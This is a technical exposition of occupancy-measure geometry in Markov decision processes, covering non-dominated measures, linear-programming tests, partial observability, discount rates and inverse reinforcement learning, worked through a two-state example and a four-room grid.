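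Since a linear program on a polytope always has a solution at a vertex, this gives a second proof that some deterministic policy is optimal. With an extra constraint, this can fail. Let the reward be 1 in B, and allow at most half a discounted visit to B. Always staying in A earns nothing, and the two other deterministic behaviours exceed the limit. The best return is ½, which the agent can get by leaving A with probability 1/3 at each step and then staying in B, with measure (1, ½, ½, 0). The limit cuts the triangle, and the new vertices belong to policies that randomise.

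Nonlinear objectives can also move the optimum off the corners. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) treats goals such as exploration, diversity and imitation as functions on the occupancy polytope. The achievable set stays the same, but the best point may lie in the interior, and solving the usual Bellman equation no longer finds it.

Luo and Pappas (2026) show in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that policies at vertices joined by an edge of the polytope differ in the action taken in exactly one state. They work with long-run averages instead of discounted sums, and they assume that a policy's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts. The two-state example violates that assumption, since an agent that always stays remains in its starting state, but the sides of its triangle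 still fit the pattern. "Always stay" and "move once, then stay" differ only in A, and "move once, then stay" and "alternate" differ only in B. The third side joins "always stay" and "alternate". The agent that always stays never leaves A, so it can also be described as "stay in A, move in B", which differs from "alternate" only in A.

In the four-room grid, there are 104 × 3 = 312 ways to change a deterministic policy in a single state, while the total number of deterministic policies has 63 digits. Algorithms that list the frontier therefore move from each vertex to its neighbours rather than checking every policy.

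### The missing fourth corner

The two-state example has four deterministic policies but only three vertices, because "stay in A, stay in B" and "stay in A, move in B" share the vertex (2, 0, 0, 0).

Now let the agent start in B with a small probability ε. The two policies separate into

(2 − 2ε, 0, 2ε, 0) and (2 − ε, 0, 0, ε)

and the triangle becomes a quadrilateral. The side between these two points gets shorter as ε falls, and at ε = 0 it is gone. Mifrani and Noll use a similar device in their proofs. They alter the transition probabilities slightly so that every policy reaches every state, count the vertices, and then let the alteration shrink to nothing. In their setting the number of vertices is the number of deterministic policies, provided that policies which differ only where the agent never goes count as one.

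The merging complicates computation. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, moves from vertex to vertex along the edges. At (2, 0, 0, 0) it can switch the action in B and stay at the same vertex. A series of such steps could in principle repeat forever, so Mifrani and Noll include a rule against cycling in their algorithm.

### Adding up over actions

Summing over actions, f = Dx, maps the triangle's three corners to the state measures (2, 0), (1, 1) and (4/3, 2/3). These points lie on one line, so the triangle collapses to the segment from (2, 0) to (1, 1). The alternating policy was a corner of the triangle, but its state measure (4/3, 2/3) lies inside the segment, as the average of the endpoints with the earlier biased coin's weights, 1/3 and 2/3.

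Luo and Pappas study a projection that maps each occupancy measure to its totals of several costs. They prove that every corner of the projected set is the image of some corner of the original set, but a corner of the original set need not map to a corner of the projected set. The argument works for any linear map. For example, if a wire cube is held with one corner pointing straight at a lamp, its shadow is a hexagon. Six of the cube's eight corners land on the corners of the hexagon, and the other two land in the middle.

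In the two-state example, the occupancy measures that sum over actions to (4/3, 2/3) form a line segment across the triangle, with alternating at one end and the fair coin in A at the other. These policies differ in how often the agent moves, which the sum over actions discards. A state reward can't depend on how often the agent moves either, so no state reward makes alternating strictly best.

Rawat's machine shows the same effect in a less artificial setting. With γ = 0.9 and a good machine at the start, an owner who replaces even good machines has state measure (10, 0), and one who never replaces has about (1.8, 8.2). The sensible policy, which keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one, has about (6.9, 3.1). This is a weighted average of the other two, with weight 18/29 on constant replacement. The sensible policy is the best under Rawat's rewards, which include a charge for replacement.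 If the reward depended only on the machine's condition, it could never be the only best policy from this start.

Projection can preserve every vertex. If an agent in A had to go to either B or C and stay there, the two policies would visit different states and both would remain vertices. But the set of state measures always has fewer dimensions. On the four-room grid, the 416 counts must satisfy 104 equations, which leaves 312 dimensions, while the 104 state totals have a fixed sum, which leaves at most 103.

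The same geometry applies when the designer tracks only a few features of behaviour. For problems with a fixed number of steps, *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) projects the occupancy polytope onto expected feature totals, and deterministic policies again produce all the corners of the projection. The choice of features determines which corners of the polytope remain corners after projection. If the features are the discounted visits to B and the discounted number of moves, the three behaviours in the two-state example map to (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2/3, 2). These points form a triangle, so alternating is a corner again.

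### When the agent can't see its state

So far the agent has known which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, it receives only an observation, and several states may produce the same observation. A memoryless policy chooses each action based only on the current observation.

Suppose the agent can't tell A from B. A memoryless policy is then a single number θ, the probability of moving, and it is the same in both states. Solving the flow equations gives

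f(A) = 2(1 + θ)/(1 + 2θ) and f(B) = 2θ/(1 + 2θ)

As θ goes from 0 to 1, the state-action measure traces a curve through the triangle from (2, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 4/3, 0, 2/3), passing through (¾, ¾, ¼, ¼) at θ = ½. The count for staying in B is zero everywhere on the straight line between the end points but ¼ at θ = ½, so the curve leaves the line and the achievable set is not convex. A stationary policy with the measure at the line's midpoint, (1, 2/3, 0, 1/3), would have to move with probability 0.4 in A and probability 1 in B, but the agent can't tell the two states apart.

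The probability of moving must also be the same in both states, which means qu = pv. This equation is polynomial but not linear. Müller and Montúfar show that polynomial equations and inequalities describe the achievable set for memoryless policies in general. The measures are ratios of polynomials in the policy's probabilities, and their degree is at most the number of states compatible with the observations on which the policy can vary. In the example that number is two, and the count for staying in B, 2θ(1 − θ)/(1 + 2θ), has degree two.

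The loss of convexity makes the best policy harder to find. Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever it stays in B. Both deterministic memoryless policies earn 0, since one never gets to B and the other never stays there. The best memoryless policy moves with probability about 0.37 and earns about 0.27, so checking only the deterministic policies is no longer enough. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large problems. A search that improves step by step can also get stuck at a policy that is only locally best. Müller and Montúfar nevertheless solve a small grid navigation problem by optimising the linear reward under the polynomial constraints. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) develops this into a solution method.

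### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, the set of occupancy measures need not be a polytope. Müller and Montúfar cite results for countably many states and actions showing that the set is still convex and closed, and that its extreme points still come from deterministic stationary policies. However, the set may have infinitely many extreme points, as a disc does.

Without further conditions, a best policy may not exist. For example, suppose the states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and in state n the agent can either move to state n + 1 for no reward or stop and collect a final reward of 2ⁿ × n/(n + 1). With γ = ½ and a start in state 0, discounting cancels the factor 2ⁿ, so stopping in state n is worth n/(n + 1). Stopping one state later is therefore always better, but an agent that never stops earns nothing, so no policy is best.

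Bounded rewards would rule this out. Rawat gives a weaker condition that lets rewards grow from state to state as long as discounting shrinks them faster. Formally, the rewards must stay within a fixed multiple of some weight w(s) ≥ 1, and the expected weight may grow by at most a factor λ per step, with γλ < 1. The condition only just fails in the stopping problem, where γ is ½ and the rewards grow by a factor approaching 2.

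Models that allow general state spaces often replace discounting with a process that eventually stops. Discounting is the special case in which the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the faces of the set of occupancy measures for these models, with and without extra linear constraints. According to its subtitle, finite mixtures of deterministic policies are sufficient. Luo and Pappas give a sharper bound for their finite problems, where a mixture of at most K deterministic policies achieves the optimum if there are K costs to trade off and the preference always favours lowering any one of them.

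## Deciding whether an occupancy measure is non-dominated

The state-action measure of alternating between A and B is a corner of the triangle of state-action measures, but its state measure lies between those of two other policies. So a state-action reward can make alternating strictly best, but a state reward can't. Whether a policy can be strictly best depends on which rewards we allow, the starting state, and how we define "best".

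### Strictly best for some reward

Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, calls a state measure dominated if removing it from the list of all deterministic policies' measures never lowers the optimal value, whatever the state reward. In a later version of the same work, Turner and colleagues put this the other way round. A measure f from state s is non-dominated if some state reward r and some discount rate between 0 and 1 give

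f · r > f′ · r for every other measure f′ from s.

The comparison is with other measures, not other policies. The two policies that share the measure (2, 0) tie under every reward, so in a comparison between policies neither could be strictly best.

With the reward (1, 0), the measures (2, 0), (1, 1) and (4/3, 2/3) earn 2, 1 and 4/3, so always staying is non-dominated. With (0, 1), moving once and then staying earns the most, so it is non-dominated too. Under any reward, alternating earns 1/3 of what always staying earns plus 2/3 of what moving once and then staying earns. It can never earn more than both, so it is dominated. The same holds for a general γ, with weights γ/(1+γ) and 1/(1+γ). Turner compares this with chocolate and bananas. If each has a fixed value, taking half of each is never strictly better than taking only the more valuable one.

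Optimality alone is too weak a test, since every policy is optimal for a constant reward, but some of the literature uses it. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, study planning when the designer knows only that the reward lies in some polytope, for instance because a user's answers to a few questions about their preferences have ruled out other rewards. They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward in the polytope, allowing ties (≥ in place of >). If the polytope contains a constant reward, every policy is nondominated by this definition.

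This does little harm to Regan and Boutilier's purpose, which is to find the policy whose worst regret across the possible rewards is smallest. A policy's regret under a reward is how far it falls short of the best policy for that reward. To compute the worst case, they need an optimal policy for each possible reward. Extra policies on the list slow the computation but don't change the answer.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, speed up the same computation. Their formula for non-dominance uses a strict inequality (>), but they describe a non-dominated policy as one that is optimal for some feasible reward. No policy can satisfy the formula as written, because it compares the policy's measure with all valid measures, including itself. If the formula is meant to cover only all *other* measures, the definition is strict, like Turner's.

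| Work | Condition | Allowed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | strictly best | all state rewards |
| Regan and Boutilier | optimal, ties allowed | state-action rewards in a bounded polytope |
| Oh and Kim | strictly best in the formula, optimal in the text | state-action rewards in a bounded polytope |

So two papers can report different numbers of non-dominated policies for the same MDP and both be correct. From here on, "non-dominated" means strictly best.

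### Which rewards, and from which start

If the reward can be any function of state and action, every deterministic policy has a non-dominated occupancy measure. A reward of 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for all other actions gives the policy 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1−γ). Any policy with a different state-action measure takes some other action with positive probability in a state it visits, so it earns less. For the alternating policy, this reward is 1 for each move.

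The question is therefore only interesting for smaller classes of rewards, and the number of nondominated policies depends heavily on how many free parameters the reward has. Regan and Boutilier generated random MDPs with 64 states and found an average of about 2 nondominated policies with two parameters, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,100 with eight. The number of states had much less effect. With the reward fixed at two yes-or-no attributes, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average only from about 3.5 to about 11. This fits the geometry, because a policy's value under a reward with k parameters is the dot product of those parameters with k totals of the agent's behaviour. The test therefore takes place in k dimensions however many states there are.

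Requiring rewards to be positive, or to lie between 0 and 1, does not change the frontier. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to every policy's return, and multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return by the same number. Turner and colleagues use these two operations to fit any reward function into any given interval without changing which measure is strictly best.

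Other restrictions do shrink it. Suppose the designer knows that B is worth at least as much as A. Then always staying in A does as well as moving once if the two states are worth the same, and worse otherwise. That policy is nondominated under Regan and Boutilier's definition but dominated under the strict definition.

A strict definition can also exclude too many measures. Suppose an agent can move from A to B by walking or running, with identical consequences. Turner and colleagues call such actions equivalent. A state reward is the same for both, so if we compare state-action measures, the two tie and neither is strictly best. Discarding both would leave no way to reach B. To avoid this, we merge all measures that give the same return under every allowed reward before applying the test. For state rewards, this means comparing state measures, which are the same for walking and running.

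The starting state matters in a less obvious way. Always staying is non-dominated if the agent starts in A, and by symmetry also if it starts in B. Now let it start in either with probability ½. The four deterministic policies have these measures:

- stay in both, (1, 1)
- stay in A, move from B, (3/2, 1/2)
- move from A, stay in B, (1/2, 3/2)
- move in both, (1, 1)

The occupancy measure of always staying is now halfway between those of two other policies, so it is dominated. A reward that makes it worth staying in A makes it worth leaving B, and both choices affect the expected return because the start is random. Regan and Boutilier note that, more generally, if the agent might start in any state, maximising the expected return from the start requires acting optimally in every state.

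### Pareto dominance

In research on MDPs with several objectives, "non-dominated" has a different meaning. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy Pareto-dominates. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) calls these the non-dominated policies and proves that their returns lie on the boundary of the polytope of achievable returns.

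Let the two objectives be the discounted time spent in A and in B. These times always add up to 2, so a policy can increase one only by decreasing the other. Every policy is therefore on the Pareto front, including alternating, although no weighting of the two objectives makes alternating strictly best. Every policy is also on the Pareto front in any other MDP if the objectives are the discounted visits to each state.

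A policy can also be on the frontier even though another policy Pareto-dominates it. Suppose the objectives are to maximise discounted time in A and the discounted number of moves. Moving once and then staying scores (1, 1), and alternating scores (4/3, 2), so alternating Pareto-dominates it. But with a reward of −1 for each visit to A and −½ for each move, moving once scores −1.5, always staying scores −2 and alternating scores about −2.33. Pareto dominance assumes that more of each objective is better, whereas the frontier includes policies that are optimal for rewards that penalise those objectives.

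The corners of the polytope of returns that lie on the Pareto front are exactly the returns that are strictly best for some weighting with all weights positive. Luo and Pappas point out that every other Pareto-optimal point is a convex combination of these corners. They add that with K objectives and a nonlinear goal, the best policy may have to randomise in as many as K states.

A dominated measure can even be the unique optimum for a nonlinear goal. Suppose a designer divides the time a policy spends in A by 2, the most any policy can spend there, divides the time it spends in B by 1, the most any policy can spend there, and wants to maximise the smaller fraction. Always staying scores 0 and moving once scores 1/2. Alternating gives 2/3 for both states, and no policy scores higher. Calling a measure dominated therefore means only that nobody who maximises an expected discounted sum of the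 allowed rewards has to use it.

### Non-dominated measures are the corners of the hull

From a given start, the deterministic policies have a finite set of distinct occupancy measures. The non-dominated ones are exactly the vertices of the set's convex hull. For state rewards, this hull contains all achievable state measures and no others, because every policy's measure is a weighted average of the deterministic policies' measures. Including stochastic policies in the comparison therefore doesn't change which measures are non-dominated.

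One half of the proof is the argument about alternating. If a measure f is a convex combination of other measures, its return under any reward is the same weighted average of their returns, so one of them must have a return at least as high as f's.

For the other half, suppose f is not a convex combination of the others. Let H be the convex hull of the others, let h be the point of H closest to f, and let the reward be r = f − h. No point y of H has a higher return than h, because otherwise a small step from h towards y would stay inside H and end closer to f, contradicting the choice of h. The return of f exceeds that of h by r · (f − h) = ‖f − h‖², which is positive because f is not in H. So f has a strictly higher return than every point of H.

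The policy that always stays has occupancy measure f = (2, 0). The closest point to f on the segment between the other two measures is (4/3, 2/3), and subtracting it from f gives the reward r = (2/3, −2/3). Under this reward, the returns are 4/3 for always staying, 4/9 for alternating and 0 for moving once. A proof that finds the reward is useful in practice because people often want to know the reward itself.

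It follows that we can delete all the dominated measures at once without changing the optimal value of any reward. By definition, deleting a single dominated measure changes no optimal value, but deleting several could if they were each other's only substitutes, as with walking and running. Merging identical measures prevents this, because a linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a vertex, and the vertices are the measures we keep.

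Turner and colleagues reach the same conclusion without using the hull. Suppose several measures tie for best under a reward r. The rewards for which two different measures tie form a hyperplane, which has zero volume, so almost any small change to r breaks all the ties. If the change is small enough, the new best measure is one of those that tied before. It is now strictly best, so it is non-dominated, and it was already optimal for r. They suggest that this could reduce the computation needed to find optimal values for many rewards in one environment.

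The result concerns the best return for a known reward, so it doesn't guarantee that a non-dominated policy is the best single choice when the reward is unknown. Suppose both state rewards lie between 0 and 1. Always staying and moving once each have a worst regret of 1, the first when only B gives a reward and the second when only A does. Alternating has a worst regret of only 2/3. Oh and Kim correctly argue that a policy with minimal worst regret never needs to include dominated policies in its random mixture, but this holds only because a mixture can replace them. Tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between always staying and moving once has a worst regret of 1/2, lower than that of any of the three deterministic behaviours.

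### Testing a measure against a list

The hull theorem turns into a linear program. To test f against a list of other measures, look for the reward that gives f the largest lead over its closest rival:

maximise δ
subject to (f − f′) · r ≥ δ for every other measure f′
and −1 ≤ r(s) ≤ 1 for every state s.

If the largest δ is positive, f is non-dominated and r is a reward that proves it; if δ is zero, f is dominated. The bounds on r keep δ finite, since doubling a reward doubles the lead. Regan and Boutilier use a program of this form to search for what they call a witness reward, with the constraints of their reward polytope in place of the bounds.

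For alternating, the constraints are

δ ≤ ⅔ (r(B) − r(A)), from always staying
δ ≤ ⅓ (r(A) − r(B)), from moving once.

One right-hand side is positive only when the other is negative. Adding 1/3 of the first inequality to 2/3 of the second cancels the rewards and proves that δ ≤ 0. The multipliers 1/3 and 2/3 are the weights with which the other two measures average to (4/3, 2/3). In general, the dual of the program finds the convex combination of the other measures closest to f, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences, and the largest δ equals that distance. For the policy of always staying, both are 4/3. The program returns evidence that a reader can check by hand, in the form of a reward if the largest δ is positive or a set of weights if it is zero.

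When the rewards are restricted, a combination can prove that f is dominated without equaling f, as long as it earns at least as much as f under every allowed reward. For example, if B is always worth at least as much as A, then (1, 1) alone proves that (2, 0) is dominated, because r(A) + r(B) is at least 2r(A).

The weakness of this test is that its program has one constraint for every other measure, and the four-room grid has up to 4¹⁰⁴ of them. Regan and Boutilier keep the program small by comparing a candidate only with a list of the policies found so far, but a positive δ then shows only that the list is incomplete. For example, if the list contains only always staying, alternating passes the test with the reward (0, 1) because it earns 2/3 and always staying earns 0, yet moving once earns 1. Regan and Boutilier therefore solve the MDP for the witness reward and add to the list the policy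 that is optimal for it, rather than the candidate.

### Testing with values of next states

For state rewards, we can test this without a list. The derivation below starts from a step in a proof by Turner and colleagues, but the result is not a theorem taken from the works named above. A state reward is the same whatever the agent does in the state, so the actions differ only in where they lead. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, it picks an action with the highest expected optimal value at the next step.

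*Claim.* Let π be a deterministic policy and f its state measure from a given start, with γ above 0. Then f is non-dominated if and only if there are numbers V(s), one for each state, such that in every state s that π visits

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) > Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every action a whose transition probabilities in s differ from those of π(s).

Suppose we have such numbers. Choose the reward

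r(s) = V(s) − γ maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

in every state. This is the Bellman equation rearranged, and the Bellman equation has only one solution, so V is the optimal value function for r. By the formula for lost value in the previous section, a policy that is optimal from the start takes only maximising actions in the states it visits. In the states that π visits, those are π's own action and any equivalent ones. So an optimal policy begins where π begins, moves on with the same probabilities, and ends up with the same measure. Every other measure earns strictly less.

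Now suppose that f is strictly best for some reward r, and let V be the optimal values under r. We may assume that π also acts optimally in states it never visits, since changing it there doesn't affect f. If the inequality failed in some visited state s, there would be an action a with different transition probabilities that does as well there as π(s). Switching to a in s would give another optimal policy. Could this policy have the same measure f? Both policies would then satisfy the flow equations with the same f, and subtracting one set of equations from the other leaves

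γ f(s) [P(s′ | s, π(s)) − P(s′ | s, a)] = 0 for every s′.

If the second policy's measure were also f, the two actions would have the same transition probabilities, because γ and f(s) are positive. They don't, so the second policy has a different measure that ties with f. This contradicts the assumption that f is strictly best, so the inequality must hold.

A linear program again finds the numbers V. It maximises δ while requiring each left-hand side to exceed its right-hand side by at least δ and every V(s) to lie between −1 and 1. For the four-room grid, the program has 105 unknowns and at most 312 comparisons.

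In the two-state example, alternating visits both states. Moving in A requires V(B) > V(A), and moving in B requires V(A) > V(B). No V satisfies both, so alternating fails the test. Always staying visits only A, so its only condition is V(A) > V(B), which V = (1, 0) satisfies. With γ = ½, the formula for r then gives the reward (½, −½). Under this reward, always staying earns 1, alternating earns 1/3, and moving once earns 0.

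The test also accounts for the always-stay policy with a random start. The policy visits both states, and staying in each requires V(A) > V(B) and V(B) > V(A), which can't both hold.

Rawat's machine is an example of the test with random transitions. Under the sensible policy, keeping a good machine risks having a worn one at the next step, while replacing it would not, so keeping requires V(worn) > V(good). But replacing a worn machine requires V(good) > V(worn). Both can't hold, so the test confirms that the policy is dominated when the reward depends only on the machine's condition, and we don't have to compute any occupancy measure.

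When every action has a certain outcome, each inequality requires one next state to have a higher value than another. Draw an arrow from each chosen next state to every next state that the policy could have chosen instead. Suitable values exist if and only if the arrows contain no cycle, because one can then order the states and assign them values that decrease along the arrows. Checking for cycles is fast and requires no linear program. When outcomes are random, the inequalities compare averages and can contradict one another even if no two states are directly compared twice, so the full linear program is needed.

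Suppose actions are deterministic and the agent can always stay where it is. Whenever a non-dominated policy moves, the new state must have a higher value than the old one, so the policy never loops and must eventually stop at some state. If it can move directly to a state that it visits later, it does so, because that state has a higher value than the states in between. Conversely, any route that stops and has no such shortcut is non-dominated, because we can give the states along it rising values and all other states lower ones.

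In a square of four rooms, a is next to b and d and diagonally opposite c. An agent starts in a, goes to b, then c, then d, and stays there. It could have gone straight from a to d, so its measure must be dominated. With γ = ½, its discounted visits to (a, b, c, d) are (1, ½, ¼, ¼). This is the average of (1, 1, 0, 0), for going to b and staying, and (1, 0, ½, ½), for going through d to c and staying. This decomposition isn't obvious, but the cycle among the values of b, c and d shows that the measure is dominated without a search for the weights.

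### Changing the discount rate

The inequalities in the claim and the set of visited states don't depend on γ, as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a policy's state measure is non-dominated at one discount rate, it is therefore non-dominated at all of them. This is why Turner and colleagues can ask for *some* discount rate in their definition without making it easier to satisfy. The numbers in the measure do change with γ. For example, always staying has the measure (2, 0) at γ = ½ and (10, 0) at γ = 0.9.

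Turner and colleagues prove this by converting the reward. Given the optimal values V for a reward r at the old rate, define the new reward at the new rate γ′ as

r′(s) = V(s) − γ′ maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

V then solves the Bellman equation for r′ and γ′, so the optimal values stay the same. The optimal policies also stay the same, because they still pick the actions that lead to the highest V.

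In the two-state example, the reward (0, 1) at γ = ½ has optimal values V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 2. Moving to γ′ = 0.9 gives

r′(A) = 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8
r′(B) = 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2.

Staying in B forever is worth 0.2/0.1 = 2, and starting in A and moving is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1, as before. Staying in A for one more step before moving is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, so the agent still moves.

The best policy for a *fixed* reward function can still change with γ. Suppose an agent can go to a state that gives a reward of 1 once, or to one that gives no reward but leads to a single reward of 2. The first option has a discounted return of γ and the second 2γ², so the second is better if γ is above ½ and worse if γ is below it. Turner calls this change an optimal policy shift, and shows that for any reward function only finitely many occur as γ goes from 0 to 1. Both policies in the example are on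 the frontier at every discount rate.

The invariance therefore depends on being able to change the reward. If the only allowed reward were the one just described, the frontier would contain the impatient policy when γ is below ½ and the patient one when it is above. If the class of rewards is restricted, the test has to be repeated for each γ unless the converted rewards also belong to the class.

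At γ = 0, only the starting state counts, so every policy has the same measure from that state. As γ approaches 1, the analogous object is the long-run share of time spent in each state, which Turner and colleagues treat separately. Two policies that reach the same state by different routes and stay there have different discounted measures but the same long-run shares.

### Numerical ties

The tests depend on whether δ is positive or exactly zero, and rounding errors can make it hard to tell which. Suppose a program stores the alternating measure as (1.3333, 0.6666), whose entries add up to 1.9999 instead of 2. With the reward (−1, −1), alternating now earns −1.9999 and the other policies −2, so the first test returns δ = 0.0001 and wrongly classifies alternating as non-dominated. Checking the witness reveals the mistake, because every policy earns the same total under a constant reward.

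Rounding can also hide a policy that belongs on the frontier. Two policies with the same true measure may have computed measures that differ in the sixteenth decimal place. They then look like different measures that almost tie, so neither is clearly best. The same thing happens to equivalent actions in the second test. If one action's probability is stored as 0.3 and another's is computed as 0.1 + 0.2, many programs treat them as different numbers, and the test requires a strict preference between two equivalent actions. A program should merge measures and actions that agree to within a tolerance before testing them.

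Oh and Kim face a related problem when they move from the rewards that favour one policy to the neighbouring rewards that favour another. Rewards exactly on the border produce ties, so they require the new reward to lie at least a small distance beyond it. If the allowed rewards lie in a bounded polytope, their method will miss any policy that is best only in a region narrower than this distance. This cannot happen with unrestricted rewards, because scaling up a reward increases any positive lead.

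If the transition probabilities are fractions, exact arithmetic avoids rounding error, and in a deterministic MDP the search for cycles involves no rounding. Otherwise, it is worth checking the result at higher precision. If δ is tiny but positive, the check is to evaluate the policies again under the reward that the program found. If δ is reported as zero, the check is to confirm that the weights average the other measures to f.

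## Finding the reward functions that make a policy optimal

The tests for non-domination stop once they find one reward that makes a measure strictly best, but anyone who starts from observed behaviour needs the complete set of rewards that could explain it. This is the subject of *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is the policy's *optimality region*. The intended uses were teaching a program a skill by example and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

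### One inequality for each action

A policy π is optimal from every start exactly when switching to another action for one step never helps:

r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) ≤ V^π(s) for every s and a.

The values V^π also depend linearly on the rewards, since V^π = M r_π, where r_π lists the rewards of the policy's own actions and M = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ is the successor representation. Substituting M r_π for V^π turns each condition into a linear inequality in the rewards with 0 on one side, which is the form Oh and Kim use. On the four-room grid, each policy has 416 conditions, of which 104 always hold because they compare the policy's action with itself.

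In the two-state example, write s_A and m_A for the rewards for staying in A and moving from A, and s_B and m_B for the same in B. If the agent alternates, V(A) = (4m_A + 2m_B)/3 and V(B) = (2m_A + 4m_B)/3. Staying in A for one step and then alternating is worth s_A + ½V(A). This must not exceed V(A), so s_A is at most ½V(A). The same reasoning applies in B, and the region for alternating is

3s_A ≤ 2m_A + m_B
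3s_B ≤ m_A + 2m_B.

The region shows how far the rewards can change before another policy becomes better. If each move initially earns 1 and staying earns 0, either m_A or m_B alone can fall to −½ and alternating remains optimal. If both fall to −½, alternating earns −1 and always staying earns 0. Oh and Kim point out that the sensitivity analysis in ordinary linear programming software gives a safe range for each reward separately, which doesn't cover simultaneous changes, so they work with the full set of inequalities.

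Songhwai Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that r(s) cancels when rewards depend only on the state. This leaves the second test from the previous section, applied in every state and with ≥ in place of >. The alternating policy passes this test only when the two states have the same reward.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning call the region the *feasible reward set*, and they define it in two ways. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) requires the policy to be optimal from every state. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only that its occupancy measure be optimal from the given start. Under state rewards, the policy that stays in both states is optimal from every start only if r(A) = r(B). From a start in A, its measure (2, 0) is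 optimal whenever r(A) ≥ r(B). The feasible set is therefore a line under the first definition and a half-plane under the second, because the first also constrains the policy's action in B, which an agent starting in A never takes.

### How the regions fit together

If a policy is optimal under r and under r′, it is also optimal under r + r′, because its return under r + r′ is the sum of its returns under r and r′, and no policy can beat it on either one. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. The reward functions that make a policy optimal therefore form a *convex cone*, a set of rays from the origin that contains everything between any two of them.

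These are the cones for the three measures that an agent can achieve from A with deterministic policies:

| Measure | Optimal when |
|---|---|
| Always stay | 2s_A ≥ m_A + s_B and 3s_A ≥ 2m_A + m_B |
| Move once, then stay | m_A + s_B ≥ 2s_A and 3s_B ≥ m_A + 2m_B |
| Alternate | 2m_A + m_B ≥ 3s_A and m_A + 2m_B ≥ 3s_B |

Each inequality appears twice, once in each direction, because it marks the border between two regions. Together the regions cover the space of rewards, since every reward has a deterministic optimal policy. They overlap only on their borders, where more than one measure is optimal.

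Kim and colleagues describe the set of reward functions that make a policy optimal as the *normal cone* of the occupancy polytope at the policy's measure. The cone contains every reward for which no other point in the polytope has a higher return. At a corner, these rewards can point in many directions, so the cone has volume. In the middle of an edge, the reward must give every point on the edge the same return, so the cone is flat. In the interior, only rewards that give every policy the same return qualify.

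Every cone is unbounded and contains the constant rewards. Oh and Kim draw the regions as bounded polygons, but only because they assume that the possible rewards lie in a bounded set.

### Building a reward from its values

The inequalities are good for checking a reward that someone proposes. To produce one, it's easier to start from the values. Choose any number V(s) for each state and set

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − penalty(s, a),

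where the penalty is zero for the policy's own actions and zero or positive for all others. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, credit this formula to Metelli and co-authors (2021).

Like the formula for state rewards in the previous section, this formula is a rearrangement of the Bellman equation. Under r, the policy's own actions have value V(s) and any other action has value V(s) minus its penalty, so V is the optimal value function. The formula also yields every reward in the region. Given a reward under which π is optimal, let V be the optimal value function, and let the penalty for action a in state s be the amount an agent loses by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. Rearranging the Bellman equation then gives the formula.

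If every other action has a positive penalty, π is the only optimal policy. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this for problems with a fixed number of steps. Positive penalties in the states that the agent visits are enough to make an occupancy measure strictly best from one start.

For alternating, the two moves have zero penalty. Let staying have a penalty of 1 in both states. Three choices of V give these rewards:

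| V(A), V(B) | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 8 | −1 | −4 | 3 | 8 |

The middle row is the familiar reward of 1 for each move. In the last row, the agent gets −4 for moving from A and −1 for staying there, but it gets 8 for moving back. Under all three rewards, an agent that starts at A earns 2 less by always staying than by alternating, and 1 less by moving once and then staying.

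The formula still holds when rewards depend only on the state, but V and the penalties can no longer be chosen freely. The right-hand side must be the same for every action in a state, so each action's penalty must equal γ times the amount by which the expected next value under the policy's action exceeds the expected next value under that action.

Limits on the rewards also restrict the choice of values and penalties. Poiani and colleagues note that if rewards must lie between 0 and 1, neither the values nor the penalties can exceed 1/(1−γ). *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that values and penalties that give a reward within the limits under the true transition probabilities can give one outside them under probabilities estimated from data.

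### Reward shaping

The part of the formula that contains V has no effect on which policy is best. Suppose the agent goes from A to B and back again, with γ = ½. The V terms contribute V(A) − ½V(B) on the first step, ½(V(B) − ½V(A)) on the second, and so on. The later terms cancel in pairs, so only the first V(A) remains. Every policy starting from A gains this same amount, so their ranking depends only on the penalties.

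Designers use this to help programs learn. A program may need a very long time to find a distant goal, so designers may add a bonus for progress, but a poorly chosen bonus can change the best policy. Suppose the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each move from A to B. Always staying still earns 2, but alternating now earns 4/3 + 4/3 = 8/3, because the agent collects the bonus on every round trip.

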